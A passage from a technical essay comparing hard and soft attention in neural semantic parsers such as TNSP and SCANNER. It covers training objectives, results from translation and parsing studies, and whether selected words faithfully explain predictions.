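Sampled hard attention scored 1.77 BLEU points below soft attention. Replacing the sampling with the full sum recovered only 0.40 points, so more than three quarters of the loss remained. This is a problem for the explanation based on differentiability, because with the full sum, hard attention's objective $\sum_i \alpha_i \log f_i$ is a smooth function of every parameter and ordinary backpropagation can train it.

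The effect of the bound is clearest in the comparison between exact marginal likelihood and hard attention with the full sum. The two objectives differ only in whether the logarithm is taken before or after the sum. Using the bound lowered accuracy by 1.89 points, almost five times the effect of sampling.

Two of the paper's tables give sampled hard attention a BLEU score of 31.00, but a third, which compares the system with earlier work, gives 30.42. If the lower figure is correct, sampling reduced the score by 0.98 points, which is still about half the reduction from the bound.

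Deng and colleagues found the same order in a second task, answering questions about images. The scores were 60.33 for exact marginal likelihood, 58.93 for soft attention, 57.60 for hard attention with the full sum, and 56.30 for hard attention with sampling. Using the bound lowered the score by 2.73 points, and sampling lowered it by another 1.30.

These results also count against the one-word restriction as the main cause. Exact marginal likelihood adds up predictions that are each made from a single word's vector rather than an average of vectors, yet it scored higher than soft attention on both tasks.

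### Overconfident attention

The bound also changes how widely the model spreads its attention. Deng and colleagues measured the entropy of the attention weights, which is zero when one word has all the weight. It was 1.24 for soft attention and 0.82 for exact marginal likelihood, but 0.05 for hard attention with the full sum and 0.07 with sampling. Weights of 0.99 and 0.01 on two words would give an entropy of about 0.06, and equal weights on four words would give 1.39.

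A small example explains the difference. Suppose that in a certain context the next output depends on word A in 60% of cases and on word B in the other 40%, and the attention layer cannot tell which case it is in. The predictor gives the correct output a probability of 0.9 from the right word and 0.05 from the wrong one. If $\alpha$ is the weight on A, the lower bound is on average

$$0.6\,[\alpha \log 0.9 + (1-\alpha)\log 0.05] + 0.4\,[\alpha \log 0.05 + (1-\alpha)\log 0.9]$$

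This is a straight line in $\alpha$, so its highest point is at one end, in this case $\alpha = 1$. The model then gives the correct output a probability of 0.9 in most cases, but only 0.05 in the remaining 40%. The average log marginal likelihood is instead

$$0.6 \log(0.05 + 0.85\alpha) + 0.4 \log(0.9 - 0.85\alpha)$$

which is highest at an $\alpha$ of about 0.61. The correct output now has a probability of 0.57 in the first case and 0.38 in the second. The average log-probability is −0.72, compared with −1.26 when A has all the weight.

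Training on the bound therefore favours putting all the weight on one word, even if that word is only slightly better than the next best. This is a reason for caution when reading the selected word as an explanation, because the training objective may make a parser almost always select the same word for a token even when the question leaves several words plausible.

Similar uncertainty can arise in semantic parsing. After step 1 of the running example, the stack contains only `and(`. Either `daughterOf` or `InfluentialTeensByYear` could come next, because `and` gives the same result in both orders. The parser has to learn which order is more common in the training data. But a database question usually has fewer correct parses than a sentence has correct translations, so the bound may reduce accuracy less in a parser.

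*On the Learning Dynamics of Attention Networks* found a similar pattern in image classification. Each example was a mosaic of five small images. One showed a car, a plane or a bird and determined the label, while the other four came from unrelated classes. The paper defines the hard attention loss as a sum over all five images, with no sampling. Models trained on that loss were often confident about which image mattered, whether they were right or wrong. Models trained on the marginal likelihood more often both focused on the right image and gave the right label.

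### Variational attention

Deng and colleagues' own method, variational attention, keeps the random choice but uses a better bound. Its helper network, which sees the correct output during training, proposes a probability $q_i$ for each word. The objective is

$$\sum_i q_i \log f_i \;-\; \sum_i q_i \log \frac{q_i}{\alpha_i} \;\le\; \log \sum_i \alpha_i f_i$$

The first sum rewards the helper for choosing words that lead the predictor to the right answer. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the helper's probabilities are from the attention weights. Subtracting it trains the attention layer, which doesn't receive the answer as input, to imitate the helper. At test time, the model uses the attention layer without the helper.

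If the helper simply copied the attention weights, the second sum would be zero and the objective would be the same as for hard attention. The two sides of the inequality are equal when $q$ is the posterior distribution, which gives the probability of each word once the correct output is known:

$$q_i = \frac{\alpha_i f_i}{\sum_j \alpha_j f_j}$$

In the earlier example, the attention weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and the probabilities of the correct token were 0.1, 0.8 and 0.2. The posterior probabilities are 0.15, 0.73 and 0.12. Subtracting the divergence, 0.40, from the first sum, −0.71, gives an objective of −1.11, which is exactly the log marginal likelihood. The bound for hard attention was lower, at −1.54.

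The posterior also changes what the predictor learns. On average, hard attention trains the predictor on each word in proportion to its attention weight, so half the training in this example uses the first word, which is nearly useless. With the posterior, 73% of the training uses the second word. Exact marginal likelihood has the same effect, because the derivative of its logarithm weights each word's $\partial \log f_i / \partial \theta$ by that word's posterior probability.

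In translation, sampling reduced the score of variational attention by 0.38 points, almost the same amount as for hard attention, but sampled variational attention still scored 0.53 points above soft attention. Both sampled methods used one draw and the same baseline, so noise probably doesn't explain most of hard attention's loss. On a larger English-to-German dataset, variational attention scored 24.98 and soft attention scored 24.10.

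Variational attention did not outperform soft attention on every task. On questions about images, it scored lower, at 58.44 with the full sum and 57.52 with sampling. Deng and colleagues also had to design the helper network specially for that task.

### Exact sums for short strings

Exact marginal likelihood has done well on other tasks too. *Hard Non-Monotonic Attention for Character-Level Transduction* (Wu, Shapiro and Cotterell, 2018) used it to train models that convert one string of characters into another. The models predicted the pronunciation of English words, wrote names in a different script, and produced inflected forms of words in 51 languages.

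The experiments used a small network with about 1.2 million parameters and a large one with 8.6 million. The table shows results for three versions with identical parameters. The pronunciation figures are error rates, so lower is better, and the others are accuracies.

| Task | Network | Soft attention | Hard attention, exact | Hard attention, REINFORCE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pronunciation (error) | Small | 30.3 | 29.6 | 30.7 |
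| Pronunciation (error) | Large | 28.6 | 28.2 | 29.7 |
| Names (accuracy) | Small | 40.1 | 39.8 | 37.1 |
| Names (accuracy) | Large | 40.5 | 41.1 | 36.9 |
| Inflection (accuracy) | Small | 92.0 | 92.6 | 91.2 |
| Inflection (accuracy) | Large | 92.2 | 93.6 | 92.8 |

Exact training of hard attention beat REINFORCE in all six comparisons and soft attention in five. Hard attention trained with REINFORCE did worse than soft attention in five. The same hard attention model can therefore do better or worse than soft attention depending on the training method.

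Unlike Deng and colleagues, Wu and colleagues did not test the lower bound with a full sum, so their results don't show how much of the lost accuracy came from the bound and how much from noise. Noise may have played a larger part here. They drew two or four samples at each step, but their baseline was a moving average of earlier rewards, and some of the REINFORCE runs seemed to get stuck.

Exact training needs a separate prediction from every input character. Wu and colleagues say it is often an order of magnitude slower than soft attention. They consider this acceptable for characters but impractical for translation, where each prediction must score tens of thousands of words.

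### Summing over the best few words

A program can avoid most of that cost by summing over only the words with the highest weights. Shankar, Garg and Sarawagi (2018), in *Surprisingly Easy Hard-Attention for Sequence to Sequence Learning*, select the top $K$ words and maximise

$$\log \sum_{i \,\in\, \text{top } K} \alpha_i f_i$$

With $K = 6$, training took only 20% to 30% longer than with soft attention. The experiments also included a version that replaces the top six words with six random samples. The BLEU scores in the table are for a translator that keeps the four best partial translations at each step.

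| Translation | Soft | Hard | Sum over six samples | Sum over top six |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German to English | 28.6 | 25.6 | 27.8 | 29.7 |
| English to German | 24.2 | 21.8 | 23.8 | 25.4 |
| English to Vietnamese | 26.6 | 24.3 | 26.3 | 27.4 |
| Vietnamese to English | 24.7 | 21.9 | 24.0 | 25.8 |
| Japanese to English | 18.9 | 13.1 | 18.1 | 20.6 |

The top-six sum beat soft attention on every task, by 0.8 to 1.7 points. On English to Vietnamese, where Shankar and colleagues could also compute the full sum, both sums scored 27.1.

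The two sampled versions can also be used to roughly compare the effects of the bound and the sampling noise. Both used REINFORCE with six samples. Hard attention adds up the logarithms of the six predictions, while the other version combines the probabilities before taking the logarithm, which raised the scores by 2.0 to 5.0 points. Replacing the samples with the top six words, which removes the randomness and any repeated words, added another 1.1 to 2.5 points. The bound again accounts for more of the loss than the sampling noise, though the difference is smaller than in Deng and colleagues' experiment. Some of the first gain may also come from combining several predictions at test time.

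Shankar and colleagues tested the one-word restriction more directly. They trained models on six words, then let them use only the highest-weighted word at test time. With one word, the scores were 24.5 on English to German, 28.4 on German to English and 26.5 on English to Vietnamese. These are 0.2 to 0.6 points lower than with six words, but 0.5 to 1.4 points higher than with soft attention. (All these scores are for a translator that keeps only the best partial translation.)

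On English-to-Vietnamese translation, attending to just the top word from the start of training gave a score of only 16.0, compared with 25.7 for two words and 26.5 for three. Training apparently requires comparing alternatives, even if one word is enough afterwards.

### Parsers with known alignments

In some datasets, the annotation shows which word belongs to which part of the meaning. The model can learn from these examples to select the right word, without a lower bound or random sampling. If the restriction to one word were harmful, it should still reduce accuracy here.

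Buys and Blunsom (2017), in *Robust Incremental Neural Semantic Graph Parsing*, trained such a parser on newspaper sentences. The parser produces semantic graphs, whose nodes represent concepts and whose edges represent relations such as who did what. These graphs describe a sentence's general meaning and are not database queries. The training data link each node to one or more words.

A parser with hard attention first predicts the position of the linked word, then uses that word's vector to predict the next part of the graph. A parser with soft attention learns its attention weights without these links and predicts from the weighted average of the word vectors. The table shows F1 scores on the development set for graphs built top-down.

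| Attention | Whole graph | Concepts | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 81.53 | 85.32 | 76.94 |
| Hard, with known alignments | 82.75 | 86.37 | 78.37 |

Hard attention scored 1.22 points higher overall, which shows that a parser can rely on one word vector at a time without losing accuracy. It does not prove that selecting a single word is better than averaging, because only the hard version learned its attention from the links.

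Another parsing result suggests the same. *A Transition-based Parser for Unscoped Episodic Logical Forms* (Kim, Duong and colleagues, 2021) cites a 2018 finding by Peng and colleagues that hard attention worked better than soft attention for a different kind of semantic graph. That system also used an alignment to select the word, rather than drawing it at random.

TNSP's training data have no such links. A program could add some automatically where database symbols resemble words, as `daughterOf` resembles "daughter". *Semantic Parsing in Limited Resource Conditions* (2023) describes a related technique, supervised attention, which trains the attention weights to match alignments given in advance. According to the paper, when symbols do not resemble words, someone has to write a lexicon by hand, which takes considerable work. Writing one may be practical for the 24 relations in GEOQUERY,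 but it would be very laborious for Freebase. TNSP would also lose the advantage of working without a lexicon.

### Exact training for TNSP

Cheng and colleagues could have trained TNSP on the exact marginal likelihood without a lexicon, although this looks impractical at first. The marginal likelihood of the whole logical form sums over every way to choose a word for each relation and entity. The running example has 14 words and a total of four relations and entities to predict, so the sum has $14^4 = 38{,}416$ terms.

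The sum becomes much simpler because TNSP's stack does not record which words the parser selected. After each prediction, the network updates the stack vector using the new logical token:

$$s_t = \mathrm{LSTM}(y_t, s_{t-1})$$

Closing a branch only combines items already on the stack, so the selected word's vector $b_k$ never affects the stack. During training, the parser is given the correct tokens, so the stack vector at each step doesn't depend on which words it selected earlier. The attention weights and the predictions depend on that stack vector and the question, so earlier selections don't affect them either.

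Let $\alpha_t^i$ be the weight of word $i$ at step $t$, and $f_t^i$ the probability of the correct token given that word. Because the steps do not affect one another, the sum over all combinations equals a product of separate sums:

$$\sum_{k_1, \ldots, k_T} \; \prod_{t=1}^{T} \alpha_t^{k_t} f_t^{k_t} \;=\; \prod_{t=1}^{T} \; \sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_t^i f_t^i$$

Here $k_t$ is the word selected at step $t$, $n$ is the number of words and $T$ is the number of relations and entities. Expanding the right-hand side gives every combination on the left exactly once. The running example therefore needs $4 \times 14 = 56$ predictions instead of 38,416 combinations. The logarithm of the product is a sum of smooth terms, so ordinary backpropagation can train the model without sampling or a baseline.

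Wu and colleagues use the same rearrangement for characters. They point out that it fails with input feeding, a common design that passes the result of attention at one step into the decoder's next state. Later predictions then depend on earlier selections. Cheng and colleagues' earlier parser, SCANNER, has this problem because it puts the selected words themselves on its stack. If it selects "states" instead of "border", every later stack vector can change. SCANNER uses the same kind of lower bound as TNSP, so Cheng and colleagues may have carried the objective over to TNSP, which no longer needed it.

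Exact training would require little extra computation for GEOQUERY, where the parser scores at most 722 candidates (698 entities and 24 relations) per prediction. For the seven-word question "What is the longest river in Ohio?", it would compute $7 \times 722 = 5{,}054$ scores for each relation or entity. Hard attention with its soft attention baseline already computes 1,444. If the parser scores only candidates of the required type, exact training would compute 168 scores for a relation and 4,886 for an entity.

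Each prediction also combines the word vector with the stack vector. If this layer has 150 units, the same size as TNSP's LSTM states, one prediction takes about 176,000 multiplications, and seven take 1.2 million. The two LSTMs that encode the question need about 1.7 million. Computing the exact sum for one token would therefore take fewer multiplications than encoding the question. Deng and colleagues computed full sums with a vocabulary of about 14,000 word pieces, which means 280,000 scores per output for a 20-word sentence.

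Freebase would require more computation, even with TNSP's shortened list of candidates, because the parser keeps up to 300 partial logical forms at each step of its search and would need a prediction from every word for each one. The top-six sum would limit this computation for longer questions.

### The explanation becomes a distribution

Exact training removes part of hard attention's appeal, because no single word determines the output. The probability of a token is instead a mixture of the predictions from all the words. Cheng and colleagues' complaint that any word can trigger any token applies even more clearly to this mixture than to soft attention, because word $i$ contributes exactly $\alpha_i f_i$ to the token's probability.

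The mixture is still easier to analyse than soft attention. In the three-word example, a reader who looked only at the attention weights would pick the first word, but the posterior shows that most of the token's probability comes from the second. Soft attention has no such breakdown, because its predictor receives only the average and is nonlinear.

However, a posterior distribution can be spread over many words, which would leave a reader with several partial sources to consider instead of one selected word. In translation, attention trained with exact marginal likelihood had much higher entropy than hard attention, which suggests that better training makes this spread more likely.

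A compromise is to train on the sum but predict from only the highest-weighted word. The parser would again have a single source for each relation and entity, and it would not choose that source at random. In Shankar and colleagues' translation tests, this kept most of the gain in accuracy, but Deng and colleagues found that perplexity was good only when the model used more than one word at test time. A parser that needs reliable probabilities, for example to rank alternative logical forms, might therefore lose more from this restriction than one that outputs only its best guess.

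### The missing test on a semantic parser

The translation experiments are only indirect evidence about TNSP. No published study appears to have trained a parser for database questions once on the exact marginal likelihood and once on the lower bound, with everything else unchanged. Buys and Blunsom come closest, but their parser had known alignments and produced a different kind of output.

Noise could affect TNSP more than a translation model. GEOQUERY has only 600 training questions, whereas the German-English dataset has about 160,000 sentence pairs, so random errors have fewer examples over which to average out. On the Freebase datasets, the parser also has to learn from logical forms that may return the right answer for the wrong reason. Selecting words poorly early in training could affect which logical forms the parser finds and learns from.

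Random sampling at test time is another possible cause. Cheng and colleagues say that the model selects a word by sampling, and they do not mention switching to the most probable word for testing. Deng and colleagues avoided this problem by computing the full sum. If TNSP's attention is as concentrated as that of Deng and colleagues' hard attention model, sampling would usually select the most probable word anyway, but Cheng and colleagues do not report the entropy of TNSP's attention.

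A direct test would train the same version of TNSP in four ways: with soft attention, the exact marginal likelihood, the lower bound with a full sum, and the lower bound with one sample. Comparing the last two would measure the effect of sampling noise on accuracy, and comparing the middle two would measure the effect of using the bound. Restricting the exactly trained parser to its highest-weighted word at test time would measure how much accuracy is lost by using only one word. SPADES would be a better choice for this test than GEOQUERY, which would need the least compute but has a test set too small to detect a one-point difference reliably.

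## What did the selected words reveal about the parsers?

Hard attention lowered TNSP's accuracy by about a point, but it lets a reader see which word the parser used for each relation and entity. Cheng and colleagues illustrate this with a table of example questions. For SCANNER, they measured how often the selected words matched those they had chosen themselves and those chosen by a syntactic parser.

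### Good, bad and neutral selections

The TNSP examples come from the top-down version of the parser, run on GRAPHQUESTIONS. Each one gives a question and the main Freebase relation in its logical form, and highlights the words that the parser selected for that relation. Cheng and colleagues sort the selections into good, bad and neutral. They describe a meaningful selection as one that denotes "an informative relation", but they do not define "neutral".

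The table gives their ratings for seven of the questions. A dash means they do not show the question for that type of attention.

| Question | Relation | Hard | Structured |
|---|---|---|---|
| the brickyard 400 was hosted at what venue? | `base.nascar.nascar_venue` | Good | Good |
| where was the brickyard 400 held? | `base.nascar.nascar_venue` | – | Neutral |
| which violent events started on 1995-04-07? | `base.disaster2.attack` | Bad | Good |
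| the boinc has been used in which services? | `base.centreforeresearch.service` | Bad | Bad |
| who was the aircraft designer of the b-747? | `aviation.aircraft_designer` | Bad | – |
| how does ultram act in the body? | `medicine.drug_mechanism_of_action` | Neutral | Good and neutral |
| what is ehrlich's affiliation? | `education.department` | – | Bad |

The first two questions ask for the same venue in different words. Structured attention made a good selection for the first and a neutral one for the second, which contains no word as specific as "venue". A parser can only select words the user wrote, so some questions may have no good selection.

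The question about the B-747 contains the exact words "aircraft designer", so that excuse does not apply to it. Seven of the nine hard attention examples include a word from the name of the relation, counting singular and plural forms as the same word. Two of the three bad selections are among those seven, and simple word matching would have found a suitable word in both.

Structured attention did better than hard attention on the "violent events" question, perhaps because it can select both words of the phrase. Its good and neutral lists both include the question about Ultram, with the same relation. One entry is probably a mistake, since the Viterbi algorithm normally returns a single phrase for each prediction.

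These examples do not show how common good selections are, because Cheng and colleagues chose three for each rating and report no overall rate. They could have estimated the rate to within about seven percentage points by rating a random sample of 200 questions. They also did not test whether the selections help people understand the parser or predict its mistakes.

The comparison also leaves out soft attention, which Lei and colleagues included in their beer test. The words soft attention weighted most highly might have been just as good on the same questions. The only evidence in TNSP that hard attention has an advantage over soft attention is therefore the parser's design, which guarantees that a reader has one word to look at.

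### SCANNER's trees compared with hand-made ones

To evaluate the tree of words that SCANNER produces in its first stage, Cheng and colleagues wrote a correct tree by hand for each of the 280 test questions in GEOQUERY. SCANNER's tree matched theirs exactly for 79.3% of the questions and had the same shape, though not always the same words, for 89.6%. In the trees with the right shape, 96.5% of the tokens were correct.

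In whole questions, 222 trees matched exactly, 29 had the right shape but at least one different token, and 29 had the wrong shape.

The token figure makes word selection look easier than it was. It leaves out the 29 trees with the wrong shape, and some of the tokens it covers involve little choice. Most GEOQUERY questions mention at most one entity, so SCANNER often has only one candidate when it needs an entity. Cheng and colleagues don't say whether the figure also counts operators, which do not come from the question.

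SCANNER's final accuracy of 86.7% means that it produced about 243 correct logical forms, 21 more than the number of trees that exactly matched the hand-made ones. At least 21 questions therefore got a correct logical form despite a mismatched tree.

Translation does not change a tree's shape, so if the hand-made trees have the same shapes as the correct logical forms, those 21 questions must be among the 29 where only the tokens differed. In that case, SCANNER reached the right logical form for at least 72% of the 29, even though its tokens differed from the ones people chose.

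Some of these disagreements may be harmless. In "Where did X get his PhD", a person might reasonably choose either "get" or "PhD" as the source of `education`. In other cases, SCANNER may have selected an uninformative word whose vector in context carried enough information from the surrounding words. The published figures do not separate these possibilities.

SCANNER got about 37 logical forms wrong on GEOQUERY. If a wrong shape always led to a wrong logical form, 29 of these errors came from the shape and only about eight from selecting or translating words. This suggests that improving how SCANNER arranges operators and relations would help more on GEOQUERY than improving which words it selects.

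### Agreement with a syntactic parser

Writing trees by hand for the much larger Freebase datasets would have taken too long, so Cheng and colleagues used a syntactic parser, EASYCCG, as the reference. EASYCCG gives each word a syntactic type that determines how the word can combine with others. They converted its output into predicates (words such as "founded" that express a relation) and their arguments, and calculated an F1 score for how well SCANNER's predicates matched EASYCCG's.

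For comparison, they built a simple baseline that finds the verbs with a part-of-speech tagger and picks one by its form. Past-tense verbs have first priority, past participles come next, and modal verbs such as "can" come last.

| Sentences | Number | SCANNER | Verb baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPADES, all | 9,309 | 51.2 | 45.5 |
| SPADES, coordination | 1,422 | 56.1 | 66.4 |
| SPADES, control and raising | 132 | 28.3 | 40.5 |
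| SPADES, prepositional phrases | 3,489 | 46.2 | 23.1 |
| SPADES, subordinate clauses | 76 | 37.9 | 52.9 |
| WEBQUESTIONS | 2,032 | 42.1 | 25.5 |
| GRAPHQUESTIONS | 2,608 | 11.9 | 15.3 |

(The totals for whole datasets assume that the comparison used the full test sets.)

SCANNER scored higher than the baseline on SPADES and WEBQUESTIONS but lower on GRAPHQUESTIONS. Cheng and colleagues link the low score on GRAPHQUESTIONS to its more complex questions. They also note that SCANNER learns to select whatever is useful for the task, so they would not expect it always to agree with a syntactic parser.

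On SPADES, SCANNER's lead came entirely from sentences with prepositional phrases, where it scored twice as high as the baseline. It was 10 to 15 points behind on the other three constructions. If the overall scores are averages over all the sentences, then without the prepositional-phrase group SCANNER would score about 54 and the baseline about 59.

SCANNER probably does better in this group because the baseline can only choose verbs. In "mathematica is a product of ___", the only verb is "is", which fits almost any relation, while the noun "product" expresses the connection to the missing company. SCANNER can select nouns, and its advantage here shows that it learned to select words other than verbs. That is useful, but a baseline that could also choose nouns would have been a harder test.

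Cheng and colleagues describe SCANNER's agreement with EASYCCG as relatively high for coordination and prepositional phrases. SCANNER's 56.1 for coordination is its best score among the four constructions. But many of the coordination sentences contain an obvious verb, as in "___ was founded in 1996 and is headquartered in chicago", and the baseline scored higher on coordination than SCANNER did.

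### What inspection found

Individual selections help explain some of the disagreements. For "wilhelm maybach and his son ___ started maybach in 1909", SCANNER built `son(wilhelm_maybach)`, whereas a predicate based on the main verb would be `started(wilhelm_maybach)`. The blank stands for Maybach's son, so "son" is a sensible basis for a database query, even though it counts as a disagreement with the syntactic analysis.

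A second example looks more like a fault. In "ceo john thain agreed to leave ___", SCANNER selected "agreed", although "leave" connects Thain with the missing entity. "Agreed" is a control verb, which shares its subject with the second verb, so Thain does both the agreeing and the leaving. In a raising construction, such as "___ has also been confirmed to play captain haddock", the subject belongs in meaning only to the second verb, so the actor does the playing but not the confirming.

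Cheng and colleagues conclude that SCANNER has difficulty distinguishing control from raising. The low score of 28.3 on this group fits that conclusion, but the Thain sentence contains only a control verb, so it alone cannot show that SCANNER confuses the two. The simpler conclusion is that SCANNER sometimes selects the first verb when the second is more useful.

The most informative finding is that, in sentences with subordinate clauses, SCANNER tends to select the words closest to the blank. This sometimes works, as in "imelda staunton, who plays ___, is genius", where the adjacent word "plays" expresses the right relation. But in "___ is an online bank that ebay owns", the important word, "owns", is at the opposite end of the sentence, so a parser that relied on distance would probably miss it.

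SPADES may encourage the shortcut because a verb and its object are often adjacent in ordinary web text, so selecting a nearby word often leads to the right answer in training. Cheng and colleagues do not report how often SCANNER takes the shortcut or how many answers it gets wrong as a result. The group also contains only 76 sentences, too few to measure the effect precisely.

### From a finding to a better parser

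Developers could not have found this shortcut from an accuracy score alone. Once they know about it, they can test for it by rewriting sentences to change the distance but keep the same answer. For example, "ebay owns ___, an online bank" has the same missing entity as the sentence above, but "owns" is next to the blank. If a parser answered many of the rewritten sentences correctly and failed on the originals, its developers could add training sentences with the important word further from the blank.

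SCANNER's two stages also make it easier to locate an error. Suppose it answers "which states do not border texas" incorrectly. If its tree contains "do" in place of "border", the selection failed, and if the tree contains "border" but the logical form lacks `next_to`, the translation failed. With TNSP, a developer can see only the sampled word and the relation, and a wrong relation could result from either the word or the stack vector.

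Cheng and colleagues intended the GEOQUERY evaluation to show how people could improve the parser by giving feedback on its trees, but they did not train SCANNER with that feedback. *ERASER* (2019), a benchmark for models that produce rationales, includes an example of how such training can work. The example applies the two-network design of Lei and colleagues to data in which people have marked the relevant words. One version adds a penalty for selecting words that differ from those.

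A similar penalty could train SCANNER to select "leave" over "agreed". But people would have to mark words in many training questions, which would lose part of the advantage of learning from answers alone.

### Why agreement is limited evidence

Agreement with people or a syntactic parser measures how reasonable a selection looks (plausibility). Measuring how much the selected word determined the prediction (faithfulness) requires a different test.

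Syntax is a particularly uncertain standard for judging a database parser. Bisk and colleagues give three syntactic analyses of "Google acquired Nest in 2014" that can all lead to the same Freebase query. Against a standard annotation, the three have five, four and three correct word types, so a parser could lose points for a difference that doesn't affect the answer.

Bisk and colleagues found the same mismatch on a larger scale. EASYCCG, trained on fully annotated sentences, scored 84.2 on a standard test of syntactic accuracy, compared with 53.5 for a parser that had only a small list of common words and their types. When they used the two parsers to fill in the blanks in SPADES, the scores were 30.9 and 28.4, so a lead of more than 30 points in syntax became a lead of only 2.5 points in correct answers. SCANNER scored 31.5 on SPADES under a slightly different measure, so EASYCCG, the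 reference parser, was probably no better at the task than SCANNER, the parser it was used to judge.

Human choices are a better guide to what a reader will find convincing, but they have a related weakness, because the words people mark as justifying an answer may not be the ones the parser relied on. A parser could select "venue" for `base.nascar.nascar_venue` and still rely mainly on information about NASCAR that the vector for "venue" had taken in from "brickyard 400". The selection would look good to a reader, who would then wrongly expect the parser to choose the same relation for a question about a concert venue. Training on human-marked words, as in *ERASER*, could make this problem harder to notice, because it rewards selections that look right whether or not the prediction depends on them.

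## Does the selected word explain the prediction?

The selected words alone cannot show whether the parser relied on them. That depends on what information reaches each prediction and how it gets there.

### What makes an explanation faithful

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) complain that researchers often confuse an explanation's plausibility with its faithfulness to the process behind the prediction. They consider a plausible but unfaithful explanation potentially the worst case. Their example is a judge who believes the explanation attached to a prediction that a defendant will reoffend.

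People cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by reading it, because they would need to understand the model already, and then they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help users does not test faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. The highlights would help users make better decisions despite having nothing to do with how the model works.

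Researchers therefore change the input and measure the effect. Let $p(x)$ be the probability that the model gives its prediction from the full input $x$, and let $r$ be the part that the explanation points to. Two differences are useful:

$$\text{loss with } r \text{ alone} = p(x) - p(r) \qquad\qquad \text{loss without } r = p(x) - p(x \setminus r)$$

The explanation is sufficient if the first difference is small, and comprehensive if the second is large. Suppose a parser gives `next_to` a probability of 0.9 from a full question, 0.85 from "border" alone and 0.2 from the question without "border". The differences are 0.05 and 0.7, so "border" is a good explanation. Sufficiency matters more for a one-word explanation because a question may contain two words that each lead to the same token, so removing one would change little.

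Jacovi and Goldberg doubt that any explanation is perfectly faithful, because an explanation is always simpler than the process it describes. They recommend measuring degrees of faithfulness instead. They also warn that describing a model as "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until someone tests it. This warning applies to TNSP, because Cheng and colleagues base their case for hard attention on the parser's design.

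### What hard attention guarantees

After TNSP samples a word, it predicts the relation or entity from that word's vector $b_k$ and the stack vector $s_t$. At that point, replacing the other 13 word vectors in the running example with random numbers would not change any candidate's probability.

*Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Zhang et al., 2021) uses the term "certification of exclusion" for the guarantee that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction. *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), though otherwise critical of attention, also describes the inputs that hard attention selects as responsible for the output by construction.

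Soft attention does not guarantee this, even when one word has nearly all the weight. Suppose each word vector is a single number, and the predictor outputs a relation if the weighted average is above 0.5. One word has the value 0.48 and a weight of 0.9, and another has the value 0.9 and a weight of 0.1. The weighted average is 0.52, so the predictor outputs the relation. It would not have done so with the first word alone, so the word with a weight of 0.1 changed the result.

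### How the other words still reach the prediction

In TNSP, the guarantee covers the vectors of the unselected words but not the words themselves. "Influential" is the ninth of 14 words in the running example. The forward LSTM has read the first nine words when it produces its half of the word's vector, and the backward LSTM has read the last six, so the vector depends on the whole question. The vector can hold plenty of extra information, since the encoder takes in 50 numbers for each word and outputs 300.

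Jain, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction*, object to attention heatmaps because a weight on a contextual vector reflects unknown interactions among all the words, so displaying it as the importance of one word is misleading.

In an extreme case, the meaning of the selected word would not matter. The backward LSTM has read the whole question by the time it reaches "which" at the start, so a parser could select "which" for every token and use its vector as a summary of the question. Dong and Lapata's parser without attention worked from a single summary and still answered 72.9% of the geography questions correctly. TNSP does not always do this, since its published examples include sensible selections such as "venue", but any selected vector could serve partly as a summary.

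Information about other words can also reach the prediction through the stack vector. At step 5, the stack vector already contains `daughterOf` and `Barack Obama`, which the parser predicted from other words, and `and`, which it predicted with soft attention over the whole question. The parser also uses soft attention to choose the operation that requires a relation. If it scores only symbols of the required type, this choice rules out 698 entities on GEOQUERY and leaves only 24 relations for the parser to distinguish using the sampled word.

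On the Freebase datasets, Cheng and colleagues also shorten the list of candidates. Once the system has found the Brickyard 400, there may be few alternatives to `base.nascar.nascar_venue`, whichever word the parser samples. The ranker then chooses among up to 300 complete logical forms. Its features include the similarity between the logical form and the whole question, the match between question words such as "where" and the type of answer, and the length of the answer. So even when the parser predicts a relation from one word, the other words in the question help determine whether that relation appears in the final logical form.

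A reader who sees only the selected word also cannot tell why the model selected it, because the selection depends on the other words too. The softmax compares the scores of all the words, and each score depends on a vector in context, so changing "Obama" could move the selection from "Influential" to "Teens".

Most of these routes do not exist in the system of Lei and colleagues, whose encoder receives only the selected words, but these still number about 10 to 20 in an average review. A parser that received only one word of a question would have much less information.

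### A test that would settle the matter for a parser

To measure the leakage through contextual vectors, a researcher could first run the parser normally and record the word it selects for each relation and entity. For each prediction, the encoder would then read the question again with every word except the selected one replaced by a blank. The parser would predict the token again with the stack and selected position unchanged.

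The test needs a control in which the selected word is blank as well. Without it, a token that the stack already makes obvious would count as a success for the word. The combinations have different meanings:

| Prediction from the selected word alone | Prediction with all words blank | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Same token | Different token | The selected word determined the token |
| Same token | Same token | The stack or the list of candidates was enough |
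| Different token | Different token | The vector carried information from other words |

A parser trained only on complete questions might fail simply because it has never seen blanks. Blanking random words in some of the training questions would reduce this problem. Another option is to replace the unselected words with words from a different question.

Cheng and colleagues did not run such a test. Entities would probably do well, since the word "texas" is enough to identify its symbol, but relations that depend on ambiguous words probably would not. For example, "get" can lead to `education` in "Where did X get his PhD", but it could hardly do so without the rest of the question.

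### The dispute over soft attention weights

How much hard attention adds depends on how well soft attention already explains predictions, which researchers began to dispute in 2019. Jain and Wallace trained models whose encoder and attention layer closely resemble TNSP's, with a bidirectional LSTM and the same tanh scoring formula. Each model made a single prediction about a text, such as whether a film review was positive. Jain and Wallace reasoned that faithful attention weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and that changing the weights should change the prediction.

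To test agreement, they ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by gradient, which here measures how much the output responds to a small change in the word. They compared the rankings with Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.37 on IMDb film reviews. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, it was 0.08 for one class and 0.13 for the other. When they replaced the LSTM with an encoder that processes each word separately, the averages on both datasets rose to about 0.65. This suggests that a main cause of the disagreement is that the LSTM mixes information from different words into each vector. Hard attention in TNSP selects from the same kind of mixed vectors.

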